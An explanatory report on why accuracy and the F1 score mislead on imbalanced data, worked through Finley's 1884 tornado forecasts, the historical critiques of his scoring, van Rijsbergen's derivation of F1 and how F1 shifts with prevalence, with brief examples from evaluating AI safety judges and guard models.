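# Why F1 scores can mislead on imbalanced data, and how to report performance on rare events

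## How accuracy fails when one class is rare

The F1 score is a number between 0 and 1 that summarises how well a classifier finds the members of one class. A classifier is any procedure, human or automatic, that sorts cases into two groups, such as tornado or no tornado, fraud or honest payment, and harmful or harmless prompt. The positive class is the one users want to find, usually the rare one. Class imbalance means that positives make up far less or far more than half of all cases.

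Researchers report F1 on imbalanced data mostly because accuracy, the share of cases a classifier gets right, makes classifiers look better there than they are. But F1 ignores correct rejections, changes with the share of positives in the test set, and gives each kind of error a weight that nobody chose. These problems are easier to understand after seeing how accuracy fails, which a table of tornado forecasts showed in 1884.

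### Finley's tornado forecasts

From March to May 1884, J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, ran an experiment in tornado forecasting. Usually twice a day, he classified each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States as favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes. He counted a "favourable" forecast as correct only if a funnel cloud passed through the district within the forecast period, in most cases eight hours. In July he reported that more than 95% of his forecasts were correct. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996), a history of the dispute that followed, pools the forecasts into a table of four counts.

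| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forecast: tornado** | 28 (TP) | 72 (FP) | 100 |
| **Forecast: no tornado** | 23 (FN) | 2,680 (TN) | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

This kind of table is called a confusion matrix. A true positive (TP) is a tornado that Finley forecast, and a false positive (FP) is a tornado he forecast that did not occur. A false negative (FN) is a tornado he missed. A true negative (TN) is a district where he correctly forecast no tornado.

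Finley was right 2,708 times (28 + 2,680) out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months after his paper appeared, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who wrote "no tornado" every time would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. In the part of Gilbert's article that Halbert (2021) reproduces in *Library Series*, Gilbert praised the forecasts as progress but called the scoring fallacious, because Finley had pooled forecasts of a rare event with forecasts of a common one as if both were equally hard. According to CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research body, some districts even reached 100% for all three months. A forecaster who never predicts a tornado would also score 100% in any district where none strikes.

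### The basic rates

Every measure discussed below comes from the same four counts.

| Rate | Meaning | Finley's value |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | share of all cases that are positive | 51/2,803 = 0.018 |
| Accuracy | share of all cases classified correctly | 2,708/2,803 = 0.966 |
| Precision | share of flagged cases that are positive, TP/(TP+FP) | 28/100 = 0.280 |
| Recall | share of positives that the classifier flags, TP/(TP+FN) | 28/51 = 0.549 |
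| Specificity | share of negatives that it leaves unflagged, TN/(FP+TN) | 2,680/2,752 = 0.974 |
| False-positive rate | share of negatives that it wrongly flags, FP/(FP+TN) | 72/2,752 = 0.026 |

Recall also goes by the names sensitivity and true-positive rate. The false-positive rate is one minus specificity.

All of these values are for a single threshold. Most modern classifiers give each case a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold can only add flagged cases, so recall and the false-positive rate both rise or stay the same, while precision usually falls. Finley did not attach a number to his "favourable" forecasts, but he too had to decide how threatening a map must look before he would name a district. He forecast tornadoes about twice as often as they occurred. If he had required a more threatening map, he would have produced fewer false alarms and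 more misses with the same skill.

### Why the common class dominates accuracy

Accuracy is a weighted average of recall and specificity:

accuracy = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

The identity holds because prevalence × recall is the share of all cases that are TP, (1 − prevalence) × specificity is the share that are TN, and accuracy is the sum of the two. For Finley, these shares are 0.010 and 0.956.

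Accuracy misleads here because its weights favour the common class. With 2,752 quiet occasions and 51 tornadoes, one percentage point of specificity changes accuracy 54 times as much as one percentage point of recall. If Finley had caught every tornado and raised the same 72 false alarms, his accuracy would have been 97.4%, still below the 98.2% of a forecaster who never warns. That forecaster has a recall of zero and a specificity of one, so the identity reduces to one minus the prevalence. This accuracy is the majority-class baseline, and it rises towards 100% as the event gets rarer.

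A classifier is more accurate than the baseline of always predicting "never" only if TP is larger than FP, meaning its precision is above one half. This condition has little to do with usefulness. Compared with the baseline, Finley's forecasts gain 28 hits and lose 72 correct rejections, a net loss of 44. His record by period, which Murphy reprints, shows the same rule. In the eight-hour forecasts for May, 8 of his 10 tornado forecasts came true, and his accuracy of 98.6% beat the baseline's 97.5%. In the other three periods fewer than half came true, and the baseline was more accurate. Many people would accept three false alarms for one real tornado warning, but a service with that record would have lower accuracy than one that never issued a warning.

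Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, give a cleaner example of the same reversal. Among 10,000 cases with 100 positives, their screening model finds 80 of the positives, raises 495 false alarms and has an accuracy of 0.949. A rule that never flags anything has an accuracy of 0.990. They also held recall at 0.8 and specificity at 0.9 and varied only the prevalence. As prevalence fell from 0.5 to 0.001, accuracy rose from 0.850 to 0.900, although the classifier had not improved.

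*Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* points out that the weights in a study depend on how many sick and how many healthy people the researchers enrolled, so a medical test's accuracy in one study may not carry over to a population with a different prevalence.

Evaluations of AI systems can have the same problem. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, Reynolds (2026) had a language model judge 54 outputs from itself and other models, showing it the expected behaviour for each item. The judge agreed with Reynolds's own safety-risk labels 72.2% of the time, but always giving the most common label would have produced 79.6% agreement. The judge matched none of the 11 outputs that Reynolds had labelled as risky. This was a small pilot, with only 18 test items behind the 54 outputs and provisional labels from one person, so it is weak evidence about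 AI judges in general. It does show that a judge can reach 72% agreement while missing every risky output.

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a milder form of this problem in a larger test. They asked seven models to predict whether an AI agent's coming actions would break a safety rule. Where most actions were harmless, models could keep fairly high accuracy while missing many of the risky ones. Choosing a model or a method by accuracy could therefore mean choosing the worse detector. For example, when Qwen3.5-27B had the full safety rules and had to judge the sixth action in a sequence, predicting step by step gave higher accuracy but lower recall than judging that action directly.

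### Given the truth, or given the forecast

Recall is the 28 hits divided by the number of tornadoes that happened, and precision is the same 28 hits divided by the number of tornadoes that Finley forecast. In probability notation, recall is P(forecast | tornado) and precision is P(tornado | forecast), where the bar means "given". Recall, 55%, matters to a resident who wonders whether the service will warn of the next tornado, while precision, 28%, matters to one who has just received a warning.

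Recall, specificity and the false-positive rate condition on the actual class, so each is a fraction of the cases that were truly positive or truly negative. Precision conditions on the prediction and is the fraction of flagged cases that were truly positive. The negative predictive value, TN/(TN+FN), is the fraction of unflagged cases that were truly negative. For Finley's forecasts, it is 2,680/2,703, or 0.991.

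A reader who sees only the phrase "false alarms" cannot tell which of two measures is meant. Meteorologists use "false alarm ratio" for the share of warnings that are not followed by the event. CAWCR reports a ratio of 72% for Finley's forecasts, or 72 of his 100 warnings. Baygin and colleagues use "false alarm rate" for the false-positive rate, which is the share of occasions without an event that had a warning. For the same forecasts, that rate is 2.6%, or 72 of 2,752 occasions.

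The distinction also determines which metrics change with the mix of classes in the test set. Recall and specificity each use cases from a single class, so changing the mix does not affect them if the cases within each class remain the same in kind (unusually easy negatives will raise specificity whatever the mix). The denominator of precision includes cases from both classes. If a tester adds more quiet days of the same kind, false alarms increase but hits do not, so precision falls even though the forecaster has not changed.

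### What the critics proposed

Gilbert's remedy was to leave out the true negatives, the largest cell in the table. His "ratio of verification" divides the hits by the number of times Finley forecast a tornado or one occurred, TP/(TP+FP+FN). Finley scores 28/123, or 0.228, and a forecaster who never warns scores zero. Murphy recounts that later meteorologists reinvented the ratio at least twice, as the threat score and as the critical success index.

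Gilbert thought his ratio fell well short of a fair measure because it tends to be higher for common events than for rare ones. With the labels swapped, the same formula gives Finley's "no tornado" forecasts a score of 0.966. Gilbert therefore subtracted the hits expected by chance. A hundred tornado forecasts made at random over the 2,803 occasions would produce about 1.8 hits (100 × 51/2,803). Subtracting these from both the numerator and the denominator lowers the ratio slightly, to 0.216.

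The philosopher C. S. Peirce used all four cells of the table. In November 1884 he imagined a forecaster who consults an infallible source for some fraction *i* of the forecasts and guesses at random for the rest, and he took *i* as the measure of success. If the guesses are "tornado" with probability *r*, recall is *i* + (1 − *i*)*r*, because the infallible source catches every tornado and the guesses catch some. The false-positive rate is (1 − *i*)*r*, because only guesses raise false alarms. Peirce's score *i* is therefore recall minus the false-positive rate, now better known as Youden's J, and Finley gets 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523. His two rates are what we would expect from a forecaster who consulted the infallible source 52% of the time and otherwise guessed "tornado" about once in 18 tries.

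The mathematician M. H. Doolittle proposed another formula within weeks, the square of the correlation between forecast and outcome, which gives 0.142. The same set of forecasts now had scores ranging from 0.142 to 0.966. Doolittle later calculated a version of accuracy with the lucky hits of both kinds removed, which gives 0.355, but then rejected it. He thought averages over two such different kinds of forecast were useless, and that correcting them for chance "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent".

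Wladimir Köppen, writing in the same years, preferred to give no overall score. Instead, he reported that a tornado followed 28% of the tornado forecasts and 0.9% of the forecasts of no tornado. He thought it almost as impossible to put a single number on the worth of a forecast as on the worth of a person or a nation.

There was also a case for counting true negatives. In *Verification of Tornado Predictions* (1887), Hazen objected that Gilbert's ratio, which ignores them, treats forecasters unfairly on dangerous days. When tornadoes are likely, it takes knowledge to name the one district at risk and so rule out its neighbours. Hazen argued that if an unforeseen tornado in a neighbouring district counts fully against the forecaster, correctly predicting no tornado there should earn some credit. He had in mind perhaps 50 days a year. The objection is a good one. It doesn't justify using accuracy,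 since most of Finley's 2,680 true negatives required no such judgement, but Gilbert's ratio also leaves out the ones that did.

### From accuracy to F1

Document search has the same problem on a larger scale. Manning, Raghavan and Schütze (2009) note in *Evaluation in information retrieval* that normally more than 99.9% of the documents in a collection are irrelevant to a given query. A search engine that returns nothing would then be almost perfectly accurate but useless. People who search want to see some documents and will tolerate some irrelevant ones, so the field judges systems by precision and recall, which don't use true negatives.

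Reporting both precision and recall is useful because users have different needs. Web surfers want the first page of results to be relevant and do not care what they have missed, while paralegals and intelligence analysts will read many irrelevant documents to avoid missing anything. Either figure can mislead on its own, because a system that returns every document has a recall of 1, and one that returns only its top-ranked document may well have a precision of 1. But people who want to rank or tune systems tend to want a single number.

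F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2TP/(2TP+FP+FN). Finley scores 0.37 and the forecaster who never warns scores zero, so F1 ranks Finley higher, whereas accuracy ranked him lower. F1, like Gilbert's ratio, leaves out true negatives, so nobody has to decide how many quiet days or irrelevant documents to count.

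## What F1 measures and what it leaves out

### From precision and recall to one number

The harmonic mean of two numbers is the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals. For precision and recall, the reciprocals have a plain meaning. One over precision is the number of tornado forecasts Finley made per hit, 100/28 or 3.57. One over recall is the number of tornadoes that occurred per hit, 51/28 or 1.82. The average of the two is 2.70, and F1 is one over that, 0.371. In general:

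F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The second form follows from the first because the average of (TP+FP)/TP and (TP+FN)/TP is (2TP+FP+FN)/2TP.

The harmonic mean lies closer to the smaller of the two numbers than the ordinary average does, so a high recall cannot make up for a very low precision. Suppose a forecaster had predicted a tornado on all 2,803 occasions. Recall would be 1 and precision 0.018. Their ordinary average would be 0.509, higher than Finley's 0.415, but the F1 would be only 0.036.

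A more general version, F-beta, lets the user favour one of the two rates:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall) = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + FP + β²FN)

F1 is the Fβ score with β = 1. A larger β moves the score towards recall and a smaller one towards precision. Finley's recall was higher than his precision, so he scores 0.461 with β = 2 and 0.310 with β = 0.5.

### Van Rijsbergen's argument for the harmonic mean

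The F1 formula is older than its name. Chicco and Jurman's *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* traces it to the ecologists Dice and Sørensen, who introduced it independently in the 1940s. C. J. van Rijsbergen, who worked on document search, arrived at it again in the 1970s and explained his reasoning in *Evaluation*, a chapter of his 1979 textbook *Information Retrieval*.

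He measured how badly two sets match, the relevant documents and the retrieved ones. His measure E is the number of documents that belong to only one set, divided by the sum of the two set sizes. For Finley, 95 occasions belong to only one set (72 false alarms and 23 misses), and the set sizes add up to 151 (100 tornado forecasts and 51 tornadoes). E is therefore 0.629, and F1 is one minus E.

Van Rijsbergen did not think this enough to justify the measure, so he turned to measurement theory. No observation shows which of two pairs of precision and recall is better, the way a balance shows which of two objects has more mass. He therefore assumed an ordering of the pairs and listed the conditions it should meet. For example, if a rise in recall counts as an improvement at one level of precision, it should do so at every level. Together the conditions imply that effectiveness can be written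 as the sum of a term that depends on precision and a term that depends on recall, but they do not determine either term.

To choose them, he also assumed decreasing marginal effectiveness, meaning that a user may be willing to give up one unit of precision for one unit of recall, but not to make the same trade again. F1 has this property. A system with precision 0.6 and recall 0.4 has an F1 of 0.48. Trading 0.1 of precision for 0.1 of recall raises the score to 0.50, and repeating the trade lowers it to 0.48.

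The parameter β comes from the same reasoning. Van Rijsbergen wanted it to describe a user who cares β times as much about recall as about precision, which he defined by the point at which the user would swap a little of one for an equal amount of the other. Differentiating Fβ shows that this point occurs when recall is β times precision (the chapter prints the ratio upside down). With β = 2, a user with a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.4 would be indifferent to a small swap. The formula contains β² rather than β because a small increase in recall raises Fβ in proportion to β²/recall², while an equal increase in precision raises it in proportion to 1/precision².

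All this supports a family of measures that includes F1, and Van Rijsbergen acknowledged that his model does not single out one of them. In *A Review of the F-Measure*, Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023) point out that logarithms would satisfy the assumption about users as well as reciprocals do, and would lead to the geometric mean of precision and recall, which is 0.392 for Finley. The choice of the harmonic mean therefore seems arbitrary to them. They also found that many publications give no reason for using F1, or only the reason that others in the field use it.

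### Why search could ignore true negatives

Nobody knows how many irrelevant documents a search system correctly leaves out, and the number has little to do with the quality of the search. If the owner of a collection adds a million irrelevant documents and the system returns none of them, the user sees the same results, so the score should stay the same.

The same reasoning applies to record linkage, the task of finding records in different databases that refer to the same person or thing. In *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms*, Hand and Christen consider two identical databases of *n* records. A perfect method links *n* pairs and leaves *n*(*n* − 1) pairs unlinked. With 10,000 records in each, that makes 10,000 matches and almost 100 million non-matches. The number of non-matches depends on the size of the databases, not on how hard the records are to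 tell apart.

F1 spread from search to other language tasks through the fourth Message Understanding Conference (MUC-4) in 1992, where competing programs read reports of terrorist incidents and filled in templates with the details. The organisers wanted to rank the programs, but Chinchor explained in *MUC-4 Evaluation Metrics* that this was difficult because recall and precision were often equally important but tended to move in opposite directions. She adopted van Rijsbergen's formula because it favours balance: a system with 50% recall and 50% precision scores 0.50, while one with 20% and 80% scores 0.32. The false-positive rate was also available for some parts of the template, but the analysts rarely used it. The name F seems to have been an accident. Christen and colleagues quote a recollection that the organisers took the letter from a different function in van Rijsbergen's book.

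At MUC-5 a year later, the organisers kept the F-measure only as an unofficial metric. According to Chinchor and Sundheim, in *MUC-5 Evaluation Metrics*, it had come to rival precision and recall as the main metric, which weakened their advantage of making people look at performance along more than one dimension.

Chinchor and Sundheim continued to exclude true negatives, which are the slots that both the program and the answer key leave blank. Counting them as correct would have changed the ranking of all 17 MUC-4 systems on one test set, with the largest changes for immature systems that left most slots blank. Chinchor and Sundheim asked whether a blank slot reflects a program's knowledge or its lack of knowledge. Hazen had raised the same problem in 1887, but he wanted to give credit for "no tornado" forecasts that took skill.

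### What goes missing in classification

In most classification problems, the number of negatives is known, and someone cares about those cases. Christen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that searches health records for possible cancer. Its main purpose is to find the patients with cancer, but the healthy patients also care whether it clears them.

F1 cannot show how well it does so. Suppose that Finley had the same 28 hits, 72 false alarms and 23 misses, but only 28 correct rejections. He would have raised a false alarm on 72% of the quiet occasions. With 2.68 million correct rejections, he would have done so on 0.003% of them. His F1 is 0.371 in both cases. (Extra quiet days would normally bring some extra false alarms, and these do lower F1 through precision.)

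On a single test set, F1 responds to true negatives indirectly, because each true negative a classifier loses becomes a false positive. If N is the total number of cases, the denominator 2TP + FP + FN equals N + TP − TN. Comparing classifiers on one test set is therefore safer than the phrase "ignores true negatives" may suggest. But a reader given F1, even with precision and recall, cannot calculate the false-positive rate without also knowing how many negatives there were.

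### Equal scores from unequal classifiers

Christen and colleagues built three confusion matrices for the same imagined test set of 1,000 cases, 300 of them positive. This report adds the labels A, B and C and the false-positive rates.

| | TP | FP | FN | TN | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 250 | 100 | 50 | 600 | 0.714 | 0.833 | 0.143 | 0.769 |
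| **B** | 195 | 12 | 105 | 688 | 0.942 | 0.650 | 0.017 | 0.769 |
| **C** | 280 | 148 | 20 | 552 | 0.654 | 0.933 | 0.211 | 0.769 |

B's precision is close to C's recall, and B's recall is close to C's precision. If the cases were card payments and the positives were frauds, B would miss 105 frauds and block 12 honest payments, while C would miss 20 frauds and block 148 honest payments. A bank would likely prefer one of them, and its choice would depend on how much a missed fraud and an annoyed customer each cost it.

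On this test set, every classifier for which FP = 1.6 × TP − 300 has an F1 of 0.769, so each additional hit makes up for 1.6 additional false alarms. Any single number calculated from the table will produce ties. Accuracy, for instance, is the same whenever TP + TN is the same. Ties matter more when nobody looks at anything but the score, as in automatic tuning, where a program tries many settings and keeps the one with the highest F1. A difference in the third decimal place could then decide between a classifier like B and one like C. Christen and colleagues conclude that researchers should never report F1 without precision and recall.

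### Weights that depend on the classifier

Hand and Christen found another way to write F1, by splitting the 2TP in its numerator into two equal parts:

F1 = *p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × precision, where *p* = (TP + FN) / (2TP + FP + FN)

This is an ordinary weighted average, with *p* as the weight on recall. The problem is that *p* depends on the FP and FN of the classifier being tested. Recall gets more than half of the weight if the classifier has more misses than false alarms, and less than half if it has fewer. The weight on recall is 0.462 for A, 0.592 for B and 0.412 for C in the table above, and 0.338 for Finley.

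F1 can weight recall and precision differently for different classifiers, which Christen and colleagues compare to measuring with an elastic ruler. The weights should depend on the problem, not on whether the classifier is a neural network or a random forest (a method that combines many decision trees).

The algebra is right, but the objection is weaker than it sounds. The weight on recall also equals precision/(precision + recall), so F1 always gives more weight to whichever of the two is lower. This keeps the forecaster who always predicts a tornado from scoring well, because that forecaster's perfect recall gets a weight of only 0.018.

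Christen and colleagues suggest two remedies, but both have drawbacks. The first is for researchers to choose fixed weights for precision and recall to suit the problem, or else to weight them equally. With equal weights, the forecaster who always predicts a tornado again scores higher than Finley, 0.509 to 0.415, which is a serious fault in a measure for rare events. The second is to set the thresholds so that all the classifiers flag the same number of cases, which gives them all the same *p*. This is fair, but F1 then adds nothing, since the classifier with the most hits also has the highest precision, recall and F1.

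F1 gives equal weight to precision and recall only in the sense that it weights their reciprocals equally. A one-point gain in recall raises F1 by as much as a one-point gain in precision only when precision and recall are equal.

### Swapping the labels

F1 also depends on which class the researcher calls positive. Finley's forecasts score 0.371 when the positive class is "tornado". When it is "no tornado", his 2,680 correct rejections become the true positives, and the same forecasts score 5,360/5,455, or 0.983. Accuracy is 96.6% either way.

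When the common class is the positive one, F1 has much the same weakness as accuracy. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, gives the example of programs that label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. The word "water" is a noun roughly 90% of the time. A program that always guesses "noun" for it has a recall of 100%, a precision of 90% and an F1 of 0.947 for nouns. Its F1 for verbs is zero. Powers writes that developers of real systems commonly raised their F-scores by making the program guess this way instead of using a principled statistical method, so a better system could get a worse score.

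His example shows that F1 can mislead when the positive class is common. If the positive class is rare, a program that always guesses it has low precision and a low F1, so the usual convention of making the rare class positive avoids this problem. But the convention only helps readers who know the researcher followed it. Otherwise, an F1 of 0.98 could measure how well a program detects tornadoes or, as with Finley, how well it detects their absence.

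### F∗, a version with a plain meaning

Precision and recall are proportions that each estimate a probability, but F1 does not estimate one. Christen and colleagues compare it to a student's grade point average, which is a useful summary but not a property of the student in the way height is. F1 can be read most plainly as the number of hits divided by the average of two totals, the number of cases flagged and the number of actual positives. For Finley this is 28/75.5, but there is no group of 75.5 occasions of which 28 were hits.

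Hand and colleagues proposed a readable alternative in *F∗* (2020):

F∗ = TP / (TP + FP + FN) = F1 / (2 − F1)

The denominator is now a real group of cases, those that were positive, flagged or both, and F∗ is the share of them the classifier got right. When Finley forecast a tornado or one occurred, he was right 23% of the time.

This is Gilbert's ratio of verification from 1884. It is also the Jaccard coefficient, which biologists use to compare organisms, and the "intersection over union" of image recognition. Van Rijsbergen's chapter contains it too, as one minus a measure that he credits to Heine. The official error rate of MUC-5 was again one minus F∗, as long as a program only missed details or invented them. (The error rate counted a wrong detail in place of the right one as one error, where F1 in effect counts two.)

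F∗ rises whenever F1 rises, so the two measures always rank classifiers in the same order. Switching to F∗ solves none of the problems above. Classifiers A, B and C all have an F∗ of 0.625, true negatives are still absent, and swapping the labels still changes the result. F∗ is never higher than the lower of precision and recall, and it is below F1 for every classifier that has some hits and makes some errors. These lower scores may be one reason why researchers have been slow to adopt it.

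One mathematical difference between F1 and F∗ is that E, or one minus F1, does not behave like a distance, as Powers notes. Suppose one set contains only document X, another only document Y, and a third both. By E, each single-document set is 1/3 away from the set of both, but the two single-document sets are 1 away from each other, so going through the set of both is shorter than going directly. With one minus F∗, the two steps are 1/2 each and add up to exactly 1. This matters for programs that group similar items by distance, but hardly at all for scoring a classifier.

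### Whether to use F1 at all

Powers thinks that F1 is based on a mistake and is unsuitable in most contexts. He lists seven flaws, including its focus on one class and its omission of true negatives. He also objects to its origin as a measure of agreement. The formula suits two equal raters whose labels come from the same distribution, and he finds this hardly appropriate when one "rater" is the truth and the other is the system being tested. He concedes that F1 is "not unreasonable" for people interested in only one class, and that people who search are not concerned with irrelevant documents.

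Sebastiani (2015), in *An Axiomatically Derived Measure for the Evaluation of Classification Algorithms*, proposes eight properties that any classification measure should have and proves that F1 lacks five of them. He considers one of these, strict monotonicity, so basic that a measure without it is invalid. It requires that correcting any single error raises the score. F1 does not meet this requirement when there are no hits. A forecaster who misses all 51 tornadoes scores zero whether they raise no false alarms or raise one on every quiet occasion.

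F1 also fails his continuity requirement when a test set contains no positives and the classifier flags nothing, because the formula then gives 0/0. Some researchers set the score to 1 because the classifier made no errors, others set it to 0, and most do not say which they chose. With a single false alarm, the score is 0 under either convention. Test sets with no positives are common. In Reuters-21578, a standard collection for testing text classifiers, 25 of the 115 classes that researchers normally use have no positives.

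F1 also fails two properties because the scores it gives random and constant classifiers change with the mix of classes. The last property it lacks is symmetry under a swap of labels, which Sebastiani calls desirable but probably not fundamental. His own measure, K, has all eight properties. It is Peirce's score, recall plus specificity minus one, with added rules for test sets in which one class is empty.

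The proofs are sound, so the argument is about whether the properties are the right ones. Monotonicity is hard to reject, but F1 breaks it only for classifiers that find none of the positives, which few people would use. Symmetry is reasonable when both classes matter equally, as when a program decides whether Shakespeare or Marlowe wrote a text, but less reasonable for a search engine. Calculating K also requires a count of negatives. When that count is practically unlimited, any selective system has a specificity close to 1, so K is approximately equal to recall.

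The best defence of F1 starts from this point and comes from the language researcher Hal Daumé III. In a 2007 blog post, *f measure versus accuracy*, he argued that the choice between F1 and accuracy should depend on whether the task is to tell X from Y or X from everything else, rather than on how rare X is. He would use accuracy for a program that tells pictures of people drinking Coke from pictures of people drinking Diet Dr Pepper, even though Coke is far more common. He finds F1 more appealing when the program has to tell Coke from anything else, even if Coke makes up 30% of the pictures. "Anything else" is an open class, which a new drink could change.

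His main example is finding names in text. In the sentence "Bill Clinton used to be the president; now it's Bush", the string "Bill Clinton" is a name, but it is much less clear what counts as a non-name. "Clinton used" could be one, and so could "Bill the" or even "Bill Bush", whose words aren't adjacent. Without a definite list of non-names, we can't count a program's correct rejections, which belong in the fourth cell of the table. Similar reasoning may apply when people mark passages in text. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, a review of agreement measures, mentions Hripcsak and Rothschild's proposal to use F1 in medical settings instead of Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that needs the fourth cell.

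F1 is appropriate only when the number of negatives the classifier got right is irrelevant. Christen and colleagues would instead require clear evidence that incorrect classifications of one class are irrelevant. Their test is not quite right, because a misclassified negative is a false alarm, and F1 counts false alarms.

By that test, Finley's forecasts are a mixed case. "No tornado in this district in the next eight hours" is as definite a statement as its opposite, and Finley's table includes the number of times that forecast was correct. But that number depends partly on how he divided the map. If he had split each of his 18 districts in two, he would have had about twice as many correct rejections without knowing anything more about tornadoes. For patients or card payments, the count is not arbitrary in this way, because each negative is a real person or transaction that a false alarm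 would affect. An F1 score for such a classifier should therefore be reported with the false-positive rate or the full table.

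## How F1 changes when only the share of positives changes

When a tester adds more negatives of the same kind to a test set, precision falls and F1 falls with it, sometimes enough to make a good classifier look useless. Conversely, a classifier that has learned nothing can get a high F1 on a test set that is mostly positives.

### F1 as a function of prevalence

Let *p* be the prevalence, *R* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. As shares of all cases, TP is *pR*, FN is *p*(1 − *R*) and FP is (1 − *p*)*f*. Substituting these into 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN) gives:

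F1 = 2*pR* / (*p*(1 + *R*) + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Li (2024), in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation*, derives an equivalent formula with specificity in place of *f*. Dividing the top and bottom by *p* shows where prevalence comes in:

F1 = 2*R* / (1 + *R* + *f*(1 − *p*)/*p*)

The last term, *f*(1 − *p*)/*p*, is the number of false alarms per actual positive. Finley raised 72 false alarms for 51 tornadoes, or 1.41 per tornado. If tornadoes had occurred on half of all occasions, and his recall and false-positive rate had stayed the same, he would have raised 0.026 false alarms per tornado and his F1 would have been 0.697 instead of 0.371.

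The next table applies the formula to a classifier that most people would call good, with a recall of 0.88 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. The last column is for a rule that labels every case positive.

| Prevalence | False alarms per positive | Precision | F1 | F1 of always "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.006 | 0.994 | 0.933 | 0.947 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.946 | 0.912 | 0.667 |
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.662 | 0.755 | 0.182 |
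| 1% | 4.95 | 0.151 | 0.258 | 0.020 |
| 0.1% | 49.95 | 0.017 | 0.034 | 0.002 |

F1 barely changes between 50% and 90% positives, because false alarms are already few compared with positives and F1 cannot rise above 2*R*/(1 + *R*), which is 0.936 here. Below 10% positives, false alarms make up more and more of the denominator, until F1 falls almost in proportion to prevalence. The classifier would need a false-positive rate of 0.05%, or one false alarm in about 2,000 negatives, to keep its F1 of 0.912 on a test set with 1% positives.

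Baygin and colleagues tested a classifier with fixed error rates. As prevalence fell from 50% to 0.1%, its accuracy rose slightly, but its F1 fell from 0.842 to 0.016. A reader who saw only F1 would think the classifier had become much worse.

A smaller change in prevalence also affects F1. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) compares two groups of patients with the same 100 positive cases and the same distribution of scores within each class. One group has 100 negatives and the other has 1,900. F1 is 79.1% in the first and 55.7% in the second. These F1 values imply 68 hits in both groups, with 4 false alarms in the first and 76 in the second.

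The formula assumes that the classifier's recall and false-positive rate stay fixed, but both can change if researchers retrain it on data with fewer positives. *Analysis of classification metric behaviour under class imbalance* (van Zyl and Engelbrecht, 2025) cites an experiment by Dube and Verster in which one classifier had an F1 of 0.52 with equal classes and 0.03 with one positive for every nine negatives. If its recall and false-positive rate had stayed fixed, the second score would have been at least 0.13. Its recall must therefore have fallen or its false-positive rate risen, and F1 alone does not show how much of the drop came from that.

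### The score for always answering "positive"

A rule that always answers "positive" has a recall of 1 and a false-positive rate of 1. The formula then reduces to:

F1 = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

With 90% positives, the rule of labeling every case positive has an F1 of 0.947, higher than the 0.933 of the good classifier in the table. The classifier correctly rejects 95% of the negatives, but negatives are so rare that this prevents very few false alarms, and missing 12% of the positives lowers its F1 by more. In general, the rule has a higher F1 than a classifier whenever *p* is greater than (*R* − *f*)/(1 − *f*). That threshold is 87% positives for the classifier in the table, but it would be only 54% for Finley's forecasts, because he missed almost half of the tornadoes.

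If a program flags a random fraction *q* of the cases, its recall and false-positive rate are both *q*, and its F1 is about 2*pq*/(*p* + *q*). This rises with *q*, so the best way to guess is to flag every case. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, likewise found that labelling every case positive maximises F1 when a classifier's scores carry no information. The resulting score, 2*p*/(1 + *p*), is therefore a natural baseline for F1, as the majority-class score is for accuracy. It is close to zero for rare events (0.036 for Finley's table) and close to one for common ones.

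*The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* gives an example of a high F1 that is below the baseline. In its use case A1, a classifier tests 91 sick patients and 9 healthy people. It flags 90 of the sick patients, misses one, and flags all 9 healthy people. (Chicco and Jurman write that it recognised one healthy person, but their table has none.) The classifier's F1 is 0.947. Flagging all 100 people without testing them would have scored 0.953, because the only person the classifier cleared was sick. The MCC, the correlation between predicted and true labels, is −0.03.

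In two of Chicco and Jurman's other examples, the classifiers also flag nearly everyone, but the mix of patients is different. With 50 sick and 50 healthy people, one classifier flags 92 of the 100 and has an F1 of 0.66. With 10 sick and 90 healthy, the other flags 98 and has an F1 of 0.17. All three classifiers score just below a rule that flags everyone, which gets 0.95, 0.67 and 0.18 on the three samples, so their F1 scores mostly reflect how many sick people were in each sample.

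Chicco and Jurman conclude that F1 misleads on imbalanced data, but their examples, like Powers's example of the word "water", show only that an unskilled classifier can get a high F1 when positives are common. When positives are rare, readers are more likely to mistake a low F1 for proof of a bad classifier, or to compare it with a score from a test set with a larger share of positives.

### One guard model on several test sets

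A guard model is a classifier that labels an AI system's prompts or answers as harmful or harmless. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) introduce a guard model called ARBITER, which writes a short argument for a harmless reading of a prompt and another for a harmful reading, then decides between them. They trained one version on the WildGuardMix dataset and tested it on that dataset's test portion and two other datasets. Its F1 was 88.87 out of 100 on WildGuardMix and 68.76 on ToxicChat, one of the other two, with similar averages over three training runs (89.10 and 67.98).

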